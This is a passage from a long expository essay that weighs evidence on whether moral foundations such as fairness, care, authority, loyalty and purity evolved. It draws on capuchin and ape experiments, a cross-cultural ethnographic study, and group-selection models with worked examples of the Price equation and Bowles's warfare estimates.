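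In studies by Fitouchi and colleagues, participants judged that people described as gradually indulging more in pornography, alcohol or fatty food had become less self-controlled. In other research, with more than 6,000 participants in four countries, people who read about someone breaking a rule about hard work tended to misremember that the person had also broken a rule about sex. This suggests that people connect the two kinds of rule, but it does not show that worries about cooperation are the reason.

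The evidence on whether cooperation requires self-control is mixed. A study that followed 1,000 children to age 32 found that those with poor self-control were more likely to be convicted of a crime, even after the researchers controlled for social class and IQ. But a meta-analysis of economic games found no association between self-control and cooperation. A study of Brazilian fishermen may help explain the discrepancy, because impulsive fishermen cooperated as much as others in a game but were more likely to overexploit the lake they shared.

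Moral disciplining does not explain all of purity. Fitouchi and colleagues set aside disgust at contamination, such as touching faeces with bare hands, because it seems to be a separate concern. They are probably right, and this is a serious problem for the purity foundation. Disgust at contamination has a good evolutionary explanation, but it is often not moral, and the rules about self-restraint, which are clearly moral, have little to do with germs. If "purity" covers both, the explanation for disgust is not evidence that the whole foundation is inborn.

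### Seven types of cooperation

Curry and colleagues start from game theory instead of lists of human concerns. In their theory, called morality as cooperation, moral rules are a collection of solutions to problems in which everyone can gain. They identify seven such problems, each with its own type of morality. To test the theory, they searched ethnographic records of 60 societies from six regions for signs that people regarded the behaviour that solves each problem as good.

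| Problem | What people should praise | Societies where they found it | Closest foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping genetic relatives | Duties to family | 78% | Care, in part |
| Coordinating with others | Loyalty to the group | 73% | Loyalty |
| Exchanging favours without exploitation | Reciprocity | 72% | Fairness |
| Settling conflicts by showing strength | Bravery | 53% | None |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Respect for superiors | 58% | Authority |
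| Dividing a disputed resource | Fair division | 15% | Fairness |
| Recognizing who had something first | Respect for property | 90% | None |

This approach gives a reason for including each item, which the original list of foundations did not, but it leaves out purity. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust, though the omission matters less if Fitouchi and colleagues are right that puritan rules protect cooperation.

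Of 962 observations in the 60 societies, 961 described the cooperative behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. The result is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the coders treated a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They also disagreed at first about what counted as fair division, with an agreement score of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One coder had included sharing in general. They settled on a strict definition, which partly explains why they found fairness in only 15% of societies.

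The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, asked what could prove the theory wrong. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn a cooperative act if it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That is reasonable, but it could also explain away many counterexamples. Bloom added that showing that people moralize cooperation is not enough, because the theory also requires that they moralize nothing else. He thinks they also moralize other things, including the treatment of corpses and sex with animals.

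Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to analyze the records and extended the analysis to 256 societies, which gives more chances to find a counterexample. But even finding every value in all 256 would not show which values are inborn. Curry and colleagues do not claim to know this, since they define morality as a mixture of "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions".

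### Morality from the choice of partners

Haidt and Joseph took their idea of learning modules from Dan Sperber, but in 2013 Sperber, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André traced morality to a single concern with fairness rather than to several foundations. They thought this concern had evolved because people choose whom to cooperate with. A hunter who keeps too much of the catch loses partners to other hunters, while one who gives too much away would do better with new partners. Both pressures push the division towards terms that each side would accept even if it were free to leave.

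The model has some independent support from simulations that Fitouchi and colleagues cite, in which cooperation was advantageous when the future partners a good reputation attracted were worth more than the immediate gains from cheating. *Moral disciplining*, which Baumard and André also co-wrote, fits well with the model because it addresses purity, which had been one of the main objections to reducing morality to fairness. Compassion for beings that could never be anyone's partner, such as baby seals, is harder for the model to explain. Other researchers reduce morality to harm instead, which easily explains compassion for seals but has more trouble with victimless acts.

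### Five, seven or one?

Curry and colleagues count problems of cooperation, whereas Baumard, André and Sperber count psychological mechanisms. One mechanism can solve several problems, so there could be seven problems and still only one moral mechanism. Moral foundations theory claims separate sets of mechanisms, so it conflicts with the single-mechanism view more directly than Curry and colleagues' theory does. Evolutionary models did not settle its list of foundations. *Separate and unequal* gives the current number as six, and the evidence for splitting fairness in two, which raised the number from five, is questionnaire data from adults.

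To show that two concerns rest on separate mechanisms, researchers would need evidence that one can change without the other. For example, brain damage might weaken one and leave the other intact. Different evolutionary explanations are not enough, because the same mechanism could have evolved to serve both.

Purity offers the clearest test because the competing theories predict different results. Researchers could tell one group that an unfamiliar drug leaves self-control intact and another that it destroys self-control, while describing the drug as equally clean or dirty to both. If the moral disciplining theory is right, the second group should condemn the drug much more strongly. If disgust drives the judgment, condemnation should depend more on whether users swallow the drug as a clean white pill or drink it from a bowl that others have spat in.

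## Do other primates show care, fairness and respect for rank?

A good evolutionary model shows that a moral concern could have spread. Studies of other primates can help show whether it did, and roughly when. If humans, chimpanzees and bonobos share a trait, the simplest explanation is usually that all three inherited it from a common ancestor, which lived more than five million years ago and had no human culture. If capuchin monkeys share the trait too, it is probably much older, because their ancestors separated from ours tens of millions of years ago.

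This reasoning can go wrong because similar behaviour can have different causes. Bats and birds both fly, but their wings evolved separately. Captive animals also learn a great deal from the people who feed and train them. Even a trait missing from every other primate could be innate in humans if it evolved after the human line split off.

### Cucumber and grapes

The best-known evidence on fairness comes from five female brown capuchin monkeys. Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, trained them to hand a small stone back to an experimenter in exchange for food. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh, and took turns trading. Capuchins nearly always choose grapes over cucumber, but they normally accept cucumber when nothing better is available. In early tests only females reacted to unequal rewards, so the main experiment excluded males. Each monkey went through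 every condition twice, with 25 chances to trade each time. Keeping the stone, throwing it away or rejecting the food counted as a refusal.

| Condition | What the monkey saw before her own trade for cucumber | How often she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Her partner traded a stone for cucumber | Rarely |
| Inequality | Her partner traded a stone for a grape | About 10 times in 25 |
| Effort control | Her partner got a grape for nothing | About 20 times in 25 |
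| Food control | The experimenter put a grape where a partner would normally sit | More than under equality, but less as the session went on |

The two counts come from Science News' *Unfair Trade*. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) put refusals in the inequality condition closer to half in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*. Brosnan told Science News that the experiment "implies that the human sense of fairness is evolved".

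The food control cast doubt on that conclusion, because the monkey refused more cucumber than usual even though nobody was being treated better than she was. In a 2004 reply to critics, Brosnan and de Waal noted that refusals increased over a session when a partner was getting the grapes and decreased when the grapes piled up in an empty compartment. They concluded that the monkeys could tell the two situations apart. That is probably right, but the monkeys might have been responding to something unrelated to fairness, such as whether a companion was eating beside them.

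### Why else might a monkey refuse cucumber?

Monkeys may refuse cucumber because the sight of a grape makes it less appealing, whoever gets the grape. Researchers test this by putting grapes in an empty cage, as Brosnan and de Waal did, or by showing both animals a grape and then giving both cucumber. If the monkeys mind unequal treatment, they should refuse more often when a partner receives the grape than in these tests.

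Another possible explanation for the refusals is frustration at getting a worse reward than before. In the 2003 experiment the same monkeys served as subject and partner, so some had earned grapes for the task before they were offered cucumber. Researchers can control for this by keeping each animal in one role. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) reports that one team did this with eight capuchins and saw few refusals. But Brosnan and de Waal re-analysed some of their data and found no sign that earlier grapes mattered, and a larger capuchin study supported their finding.

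In 2017 Jan Engelmann and colleagues suggested that the animals are disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them a grape but chose not to. To test this, they had a person or a machine deliver food to nine chimpanzees, with or without a partner next door. If chimpanzees mind inequality, they should refuse more food when a partner is present, whether a person or a machine delivers it. Instead, they refused more when a person delivered it and less when a partner was present. Titchener and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques, which also refused more food from a person than from a machine. The researchers concluded that disappointment explained part of the pattern, and that competition for food or the effect of company explained the rest.

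Bonobos seem to behave differently. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six at Leipzig Zoo. In a trading task like the capuchins', with both foods always in view, the bonobos refused more often when their partner got the better food. In another experiment, they refused most when a machine gave a partner better food, which disappointment with a person cannot explain. But when a person delivered the food in that experiment, they did not refuse more in a partner's presence, although they had done so in the trading task. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, too few to settle the question, and the researchers had to repeat one of its conditions because the apparatus had not shown the animals which food was going to the empty room.

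### The 2024 meta-analysis

Small samples like these can be combined. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) asked for the original data from 30 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward, and used 23 of them. These studies contained 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. The researchers re-analysed the data trial by trial and allowed the effect to differ between species, studies and individuals.

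Animals had 1.29 times the odds of refusing an offer when a partner got a better deal, so an animal that otherwise refused 10% of offers would refuse about 13%. The plausible range was 0.97 to 1.72, so the data were compatible with no effect. Displaying better food had a clearer effect, multiplying the odds of refusal by 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60), whether or not a partner received it.

The most informative comparison used only trials in which better food was on show, from 17 studies with 244 animals. The odds of an animal refusing were almost exactly the same whether a partner got the better food or it was merely displayed, with a range of 0.68 to 1.41 for the odds ratio. Similar experiments on people find an extra effect of seeing someone else do better, so the method can detect a reaction to inequality when there is one.

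Ritov and colleagues conclude that animals do not reliably show an aversion to inequality in this kind of task. That seems fair, but their title is easy to misread as proof that no animal minds being treated unequally. For capuchins alone, with five studies and 43 animals, the range ran from 0.75 to 2.66, which is compatible with a real effect but much less so with one as large as the 2003 result. A rise in refusals from about 5% to 40% would multiply the odds of refusal by roughly twelve, though the comparison is inexact because the meta-analysis also counted trials like the food control as equal treatment.

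Missing data probably did not decide the outcome, since only one of the seven studies that could not be included had reported a positive result. The restriction to studies in which animals accept or refuse rewards matters more, because it excluded studies of dogs, which have often reported aversion to inequality, and experiments in which animals choose how to share food.

In Schweinfurth and Call's review of 17 capuchin studies, results varied with the type of task. The trading task produced five positive and five negative results. When monkeys got food without doing anything, all five studies found no effect. When monkeys pulled a bar or drawer to deliver food to themselves and a partner, four of five sets of results were positive. Schweinfurth and Call think that capuchins dislike inequality only under some conditions, for example when they have worked for the food and are not very hungry.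 They may be right, but results also tended to go the same way within each laboratory, and the median study had eight monkeys, so differences in method and chance could explain much of the pattern.

Newer studies have not settled the question. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (2023), Brosnan still argued that individuals of some other species respond badly when a partner does better. Martínez, Hall and colleagues (2026) let whole groups of chimpanzees, 27 animals in total, join a trading task. The chimpanzees reacted badly to getting less when their own reward was poor, but they rarely rejected medium or good food. They also reacted more strongly when close companions were present. The food alone does not easily explain this effect of companions, but the effect does not quite match the earlier result for the bonobos, which refused less often when their partner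 was one they often groomed.

### Would refusing cucumber be fairness?

If capuchins do object to getting less than a neighbour, they have one part of fairness, but perhaps the least moral part, since a selfish animal would also want more. People also object when someone else is cheated, and sometimes when they get too much themselves.

The refusals are also odd as a response to inequality, because they increase it. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review of the research, contrasts them with rejections in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer punishes the person who made it, whereas a capuchin who throws away her cucumber has even less than before and her partner keeps the grape.

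The capuchin experiment also does not test Trivers's model of reciprocity, which is about partners who cheat. The capuchin's partner had not cheated, because the human experimenter decided what reward each monkey received.

The pulling tasks test generosity more directly, because the monkey decides what its partner gets. Schweinfurth and Call describe an experiment in which capuchins paired with a lower-ranking partner preferred equal rewards to ones that favoured themselves. The preference disappeared when an opaque screen hid the partner. A follow-up by some of the same researchers found the preference only when both monkeys had worked for the food. These results suggest some sensitivity to a partner, but they are weak evidence that fairness is older than humanity.

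Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, suggest that social animals first came to expect certain treatment from particular companions, and that human ancestors later extended this into expectations about fair shares. This would explain why a chimpanzee might resent a keeper for withholding a grape but not care what its neighbour gets. It would also mean that other primates have a forerunner of fairness but not fairness itself.

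### Comforting the victim

The evidence for care is stronger. Other primates clearly care for their own young, but it is harder to establish whether they respond to distress in adults and in others' offspring. Most of the evidence concerns consolation, in which a bystander makes friendly contact with the victim of a fight. In 1979, Frans de Waal and a colleague described chimpanzee bystanders embracing victims after the fighting had stopped.

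Apes often touch and groom each other, so a bystander's embrace after a fight may have nothing to do with the fight. To check, researchers watch the victim for a fixed time after a fight and record any friendly approach by a bystander. Later, usually on another day, they watch the same animal for the same length of time when there has been no fight. If bystanders approach sooner or more often after fights, the fights are probably the reason.

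Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, used this method with 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Bonobos of all ages and both sexes consoled victims by embracing, touching or mounting them. Juveniles were more likely to do this than adults, so consolation does not seem to depend on mental abilities that appear only with maturity. Bonobos reared by their mothers also consoled more than others, which suggests that early experience affects how often an ape comforts others. This fits the theory's picture of a first draft revised by experience, but it would also be expected if apes simply learned to console from their mothers.

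A bystander's friendly contact with the victim of a fight may calm the victim, but the bystander might also be trying to avoid becoming the next target, or to make peace on behalf of a friend who started the fight. Wittig and Boesch (2010), in *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, compared these explanations in wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire and reported that friendly contact from the enemy's friend helped to reconcile the two opponents. Palagi and Norscia (2013), in *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, drew on ten years of observations and found that contact with a bystander made further attacks less likely. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal (2011), in *Post-Conflict Affiliation by Chimpanzees with Aggressors*, found that bystanders' contact with aggressors was also followed by less aggression, and that it happened mostly between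 animals that were already close.

These benefits do not rule out sympathy, since an animal can feel for a friend and also gain from helping. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a study of marmosets, raises a more serious alternative, that bystanders find fights stressful and seek contact to calm themselves. The two motives are hard to tell apart by watching who touches whom. It would help to know whether bystanders still go to the victim when a calmer companion is closer and would comfort them just as well.

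Consolation also varies among primate species. Researchers have reported it in chimpanzees, bonobos and Tonkean macaques, but not in Japanese macaques, baboons or lemurs. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest relatives, so humans probably inherited at least some of the tendency from the ancestor all three share. The lack of reports in some monkeys makes it less likely that consolation goes back to the first primates. Researchers have also reported similar behaviour in elephants, crows, and dogs and their relatives, and *Do Ravens Show Consolation?* examined it in ravens. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for over 300 million years, so the behaviour almost certainly evolved independently in ravens.

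The apes' preference for comforting friends and kin fits the evolutionary account of care well. But these studies provide evidence only that apes comfort victims, not that they think the attacker did wrong.

### Rank, threat and policing

Many primates have rank orders. A low-ranking chimpanzee gives way to its superiors over food and often greets them with a soft grunt, even when no fight is going on. For moral foundations theory, it matters whether the chimpanzee accepts their rank as legitimate or is simply afraid of them. Fear would be enough to explain the grunt, since signaling submission takes little effort and can prevent a serious injury.

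If primates saw rank as legitimate, they would respect it even when they faced no threat. For example, a subordinate might leave the leader's food alone when the leader could never find out, or animals with nothing at stake might attack a low-ranking one that defied its superior. They might also tolerate a leader who takes the best food but resist one who attacks without provocation, which would suggest that they expect leaders to keep within limits. People make such distinctions, and they also defer to prestige, which doesn't depend on threats.

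Policing, in which a bystander breaks up a fight without taking sides, is the best evidence that high rank involves more than bullying. Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, recorded a high rate of policing in one captive group, all of it by the two highest-ranking males. The group was unsettled at the time, because keepers had recently introduced new females and two males had swapped ranks. The researchers interpret policing as a sign of "community concern". It could be, but a high-ranking male also has selfish reasons to stop fights, since disorder may give his rivals a chance to challenge him.

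*Policing in Nonhuman Primates* argues that rhesus macaques can control conflict in their group even when they intervene on one side. If so, an animal can keep the peace without any concept of impartial justice.

A leader's self-restraint may also matter. *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* (Max Planck Society, 2026) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees shared a resource they could lose by overusing it. Groups of four kept it going longer than pairs did, and cooperation was strongest when the highest-ranking animal held back.

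In both cases, subordinates have a reason to prefer some leaders to others. This makes it more plausible that respect for authority could have evolved from something other than fear, because followers would have benefited from supporting a useful leader. But the studies describe what leaders do, whereas the authority foundation is mainly about how people regard those above them. Other primates clearly have dominance and submission, but the evidence that they respect rank is much weaker.

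### Loyalty and purity

Chimpanzees defend territory together, and many primates back their allies in fights. These behaviours partly resemble human loyalty, but most of this loyalty is to particular individuals, as when bonobos console their friends and kin. The loyalty foundation also includes attachment to the group and anger at members who betray it. Joint defence of territory is some evidence of attachment to the group, though each animal is also protecting its own food and safety. To demonstrate anger at betrayal, researchers would have to show that chimpanzees punish a group member for failing to join a fight with neighbours, even when its absence did not harm the punishers.

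Purity has the weakest parallel in other primates. They avoid some sources of infection, such as food soiled with faeces, and human disgust may well have evolved from similar caution. But an animal that avoids soiled food is protecting its own health. To show a counterpart to purity, it would have to object when another animal eats the food. Chastity and piety are even further from this behaviour, because they depend on ideas about self-control, the body and the soul, which no one has found a way to test for in apes.

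## Did competition between groups shape loyalty, authority and purity?

If loyalty, authority and purity are inborn moral concerns, much of their evolution probably took place after the human line split off, since other primates show so little sign of these moral concerns. Haidt thinks competition between human groups helped drive that evolution, because groups that held together outcompeted others.

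In the 2007 review *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, Haidt began with the sacrifices people make for large groups of non-relatives, which neither kin selection nor reciprocal altruism explains. He suggested that selection between groups had added a "tribal overlay" of practices and intuitions about how to be part of a group, especially one competing with others. Loyalty fits this idea most easily. Authority could fit because an obedient group can act together. For purity, Haidt drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that shared sacred things unite believers into one moral community.

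### The evidence in *The Righteous Mind*

In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt argues that people's ability to lose themselves in a group is an adaptation that does much to help teams beat other teams but little to help individuals beat their neighbours. In *Haidt's group selection*, the blogger Jason Collins identifies four lines of evidence in the book and finds problems with all of them.

Haidt's main argument is that humans went partly through what biologists call a major evolutionary transition. In a passage that Quotables (2018) reproduces, he describes earlier transitions in which bacteria merged into complex cells, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each time, something stopped free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing, and the group began to compete as a unit. He thinks this partly happened to humans because, like the ancestors of bees, they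 had nests to defend, needy young and hostile neighbours.

The comparison has a weakness, which Haidt had acknowledged in 2007. Worker bees can spread their genes only through the colony's queen, whereas nearly anyone in a human group can have children. A human free rider can therefore leave more descendants than the people who do the work.

Another line of evidence is shared intentionality, the human ability to form a common plan and divide the work. It helps groups, but Collins points out that it also helps individuals, since someone who cannot tell what everyone else is doing is at a disadvantage.

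Haidt also argues that culture changed which genes succeeded. People who could not follow the group's norms "would not have been anyone's top choice" as partners for hunting or mating. Collins correctly replies that this is selection between individuals. Such selection could have made people more inclined to conform without one group defeating another.

Finally, Haidt argues that evolution can be fast enough. He cites experiments in which William Muir bred hens from the groups that laid the most eggs and produced more peaceful hens within a few generations. But Muir chose which groups would reproduce. In nature, whole groups seldom die out, while individuals in every generation differ in how many offspring they have.

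### How cooperators can lose in every group and still spread

Multilevel selection describes natural selection as acting within and between groups at the same time. For example, one group of ten might have eight cooperators and another group of ten might have two. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator leaves 9 + 5p offspring and each defector 10 + 5p. Everyone leaves more offspring in a group with more cooperators, but a cooperator leaves one fewer than a defector in the same group.

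| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | |
| Offspring per defector | 14 | 11 | |
| Cooperators' offspring, out of all offspring | 104 of 132 | 20 of 108 | 124 of 240 |
| Share of cooperators in the next generation | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. If each group starts with five cooperators, both grow equally fast and the overall share falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

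An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects:

average offspring × change in share = (variance between groups × B) − (average variance within groups × C)

Variance measures how much people or groups differ. B, which is 4 here, is how much a group's average number of offspring rises as its share of cooperators goes from 0 to 1. C, which is 1, is how many fewer offspring a cooperator leaves than a defector in the same group. With eight cooperators in one group and two in the other, the variance is 0.09 between groups and 0.16 within them, so the right-hand side is 4 × 0.09 − 1 × 0.16 = 0.20. Dividing by the average of 12 offspring gives a rise of about 0.017 in the overall share of cooperators. With five cooperators in each group, the variance between groups is zero, so the share falls.

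The gain soon disappears if the groups do not stay different. Suppose the 240 offspring scatter at random into new groups of ten. Chance alone creates a variance between groups of only about 0.025, so the between-group gain shrinks to 0.10, the within-group loss grows to about 0.22, and cooperators decline. Keeping the original groups completely apart helps only for a while, because the more cooperative group comes to make up nearly the whole population and defectors keep gaining inside it. Cooperation can spread this way in the long run only if differences between groups last or something keeps renewing them.

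The example also assumes that cooperators make their group grow faster. *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) reports Barash's objection that a similar arithmetic model depends on this large assumption. The objection is fair, since arithmetic can show only that the process is possible. Whether it happened in humans depends on how much groups differed and how much cooperators helped their groups.

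### Did forager groups differ enough?

Geneticists measure how much groups differ with F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups. In the example, F<sub>ST</sub> starts at 0.36, and cooperation spreads only if it is above 0.2.

In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006), the economist Samuel Bowles reports 13 estimates of genetic differences between groups of recent foragers, with a median of 0.076. They range from 0.007 among bands of the !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian populations. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* says that people in many of these groups are related a bit less closely than cousins. Part of the difference between groups comes from how they split. When Yanomamo villages in the Amazon divide, for example, close relatives tend to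 stay together, so the new villages differ more than they would if people divided at random.

Differences of this size would be too small to favor the cooperators in the example. But war can make the benefit to the group much larger, because winners may take the losers' land and losing groups may disappear. Bowles also argued that customs such as monogamy and sharing food reduced altruists' disadvantage within their group. If a group pools two-thirds of what everyone gets, that disadvantage shrinks by two-thirds.

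To see how costly an altruistic trait could be, Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, used a model based on the Price equation. The trait spreads if its cost to the individual is below

c* = 2ka × (F/(1 − F) + 1/n)

where k is the chance that a group fights a decisive war in any generation, a is how strongly altruists improve its chance of winning, F is F<sub>ST</sub>, and n is the number of people in one generation of the group.

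To estimate k, Bowles used records of violent death from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources. War accounted for about 14% of deaths on average, but the share was 46% at one site in Nubia, 3% at another nearby, and zero at Gobero in Niger. He then applied the model to three neighbouring Aboriginal peoples in Arnhem Land, Australia, with F = 0.04 and a = 2. The costs below are shares of a person's expected offspring.

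| People | Deaths from war | Highest cost, if n is 26 | Highest cost, if the group is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Without competition between groups, a 3% reduction in altruists' reproductive success would shrink their share of a group from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations. Bowles concluded that war may have been frequent enough to support altruism with quite a large reproductive disadvantage, but he added that this does not show that war did support it.

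Nearly half of the cost that the model allows in small groups comes from the 1/n term, which is the altruist's own share of the benefit when the group survives, so that part is not really a sacrifice. The value of a is also a guess. Bowles wrote that nobody can estimate it for hunter-gatherers, and in 2006 he had tried values of one-half and 1. Using 1 instead of 2 would halve every cost in the table. He also counts all war deaths as losses by the defeated side, although winners lose people too. But he leaves out the harm that survivors suffer when they lose their land.

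The death rates are also uncertain. Bowles notes that archaeologists may be more likely to study and publish violent deaths, and that they cannot always tell war from murder within a group. Other violent deaths are missed because many fatal arrows never touch bone. Ten of the 15 archaeological entries date from the last 8,500 years, which is late in human evolution.

Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, calls the role of war in human evolution one of the most contentious topics in the field. Some researchers think war has deep roots and cite chimpanzees' lethal raids, while others consider it recent and cite the absence of such killings among bonobos. Gat (2015), in *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers*, argues that foragers fought wars before farming. Lee, in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, notes that some specialists refuse to use recent foragers as evidence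 about evolution. Bowles's figures therefore suggest that group competition could have influenced genetic evolution under plausible but uncertain conditions.

They also provide much less support for the authority and purity foundations than for loyalty. The trait that spreads in Bowles's model is a willingness to help the group even when doing so harms oneself, which is close to loyalty. He did not model obedience, chastity or piety. Obeying a stronger rival and avoiding germs can both benefit the individual, so group selection isn't needed to explain either.

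### Is group selection redundant, or too weak?

One objection is that group selection is just kin selection under another name. Bowles shows that a version of his model reproduces Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, with F<sub>ST</sub> in place of relatedness, r. The example of the two groups of ten follows the same rule. A cooperator gives up one offspring and adds five to the group, so cooperation spreads if F<sub>ST</sub> × 5 > 1, which gives the threshold of 0.2. Collins therefore describes multilevel selection and inclusive fitness, the general theory behind Hamilton's rule, as different accounting methods.

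If so, biologists cannot accept the mathematics of one and reject that of the other. But the equivalence also makes Haidt's claim less informative than it sounds, because a trait can be "a product of multilevel selection" whether or not selection between groups was stronger than selection within them. Haidt's argument requires it to have been stronger for at least some traits.

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that group selection is either unnecessary or implausible as an explanation of human psychology. Individual selection is enough to explain a trait that helps both the group and the person who has it, while selection within the group should remove a trait that helps the group at that person's expense. He predicts that if humans had evolved to sacrifice themselves for their groups, they would do so spontaneously and without reward, as a bee does when it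 stings an intruder.

Pinker thinks history does not fit this account. Men in tribal wars prefer low-risk ambushes and often hang back from dangerous attacks unless others shame or punish them. Early states relied on slavery and brutal punishment. In the First World War, armies executed deserters and posted soldiers to shoot comrades who would not advance. Soldiers who willingly risk their lives tend to do it more for the few men beside them, whom they regard as brothers, than for their country.

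This is good evidence against an instinct to die for the group, but weaker evidence against Bowles's model, in which altruism lowers a person's fitness by a few percent. A man could be slightly more willing than his neighbour to join a raid and still run away from a machine gun. Pinker would probably answer that a better reputation makes up for risks of that size, and sometimes it surely does. His examples also show how much people's willingness to fight depends on pressure from others, which any account of loyalty has to explain.

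Prosocial World's *Debate on altruism human social evolution and levels of selection* collects several replies to Pinker. Haidt objects that most experiments pit strangers' interests against each other, whereas traits that evolved through group competition should appear when small groups compete. His objection is reasonable, but experiments with competing groups could not by themselves show that a trait evolved this way. If people became more cooperative when a rival group appeared, that tendency might have evolved because it protected individuals, or people might have learned it from team sports.

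Some of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. Tooby (2023), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, complains that the term has no single fixed meaning. Collins, in *Labelling cultural group selection*, observes that Pinker's critics were defending different versions of the idea, and that several were talking about culture.

### Selection on culture

Cultural group selection is the idea that norms spread because the groups that hold them do better than others. Successful groups may conquer their neighbours, attract newcomers or grow faster. The groups need not differ genetically. Haidt allowed for this in 2007, when he wrote that groups with more cooperative norms can replace others even if the groups "vary little or not at all genetically".

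Culture is a better candidate for this kind of selection because cultural differences can survive migration. Suppose the groups with 80% and 20% cooperators swap a random tenth of their members each generation. If cooperation is genetic and we ignore selection, F<sub>ST</sub> falls from 0.36 to 0.23 after one swap and 0.15 after two, which is below the threshold. If cooperation is a custom and newcomers adopt the habits of their new group, the difference can persist. A woman who marries into a neighbouring group brings her genes with her but may soon follow the group's rules about food and worship. Bowles wrote that his model applies "with even greater force" to culture, because groups differ considerably more in their customs than in their genes.

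Peter Richerson and colleagues argue that the evidence meets the five conditions they set for cultural group selection to explain human cooperation. Culture must be a form of inheritance that can evolve, people must pass on norms through it, large groups must differ enough culturally, their success must depend on those differences, and people must show forms of cooperation that this process explains best. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because reciprocity and concern for reputation can explain much of the same behaviour.

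Pinker objects that the cultural version adds nothing to ordinary history. He argues that Rome did not spread by producing many slightly different copies of itself, and that leaders design institutions on purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of their effects. Richerson replies that selection can act on any variation that people pass on, whether or not it arose at random. This seems right, and the cultural version does add something to history, because it predicts that customs can spread even when nobody understands why they work, provided that groups keep them and groups without them do worse. But a historian would still have to show that each custom spread this way, since a conquering empire may spread a religion that contributed nothing to its victories.

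Cultural group selection would explain why rules about loyalty, obedience and sacred things recur around the world, and it doesn't require inborn moral intuitions about them. Groups that failed to teach such rules would have lost members or territory, so most surviving societies would teach them. To learn them, children would need only general abilities, such as noticing what others approve of and copying it. Group competition would then have shaped the binding foundations, but their content would come from culture, and moral foundations theory would be wrong that this content is part of an inborn first draft.

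Haidt answers that culture and genes evolved together. People in dairying societies evolved the ability to digest milk as adults after their ancestors began to keep cows, and he suggests that genes for moral motives may have spread in a similar way once groups began to reward loyalty and punish selfishness. This is plausible, but geneticists can identify the variants that let adults digest milk, and there is no comparable evidence for loyalty. Even if people evolved to fit societies with norms, they may have evolved a readiness to learn whatever norms their group enforces. That readiness would be innate, but much more general than separate foundations for loyalty, authority and purity.

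## If early foragers were egalitarian, why do people defer to authority?

A general readiness to learn a group's norms could lead people to respect authority in one society and feel contempt for it in another. Moral foundations theorists make the stronger claim that respect for authority is an ancient adaptation to living in hierarchies. But anthropologists have met many mobile foragers who refuse to take orders from anyone. If early humans lived this way, they had few superiors to obey, and it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured respect for rank.

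### How foragers restrain a would-be ruler

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that members of forager bands keep themselves equal on purpose. Anthropologists had previously explained this equality mainly by the bands' surroundings or social structure. Boehm thought that band members combine to dominate anyone who tries to rule them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in contrast to chimpanzee groups, where the strongest animals dominate the rest.

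Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, describes how foragers restrain people who try to dominate others. People gossip about one another constantly, and knowing this makes most of them careful. Someone who starts giving orders first meets coolness, criticism or ridicule. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they let him know they found it funny. If mockery fails, people may ignore the offender. The G/wi of the Kalahari pretend to misunderstand him, or not to hear him, until he leaves for another band. Sometimes the band leaves instead, as the Batek of Malaysia did to get away from belligerent men.

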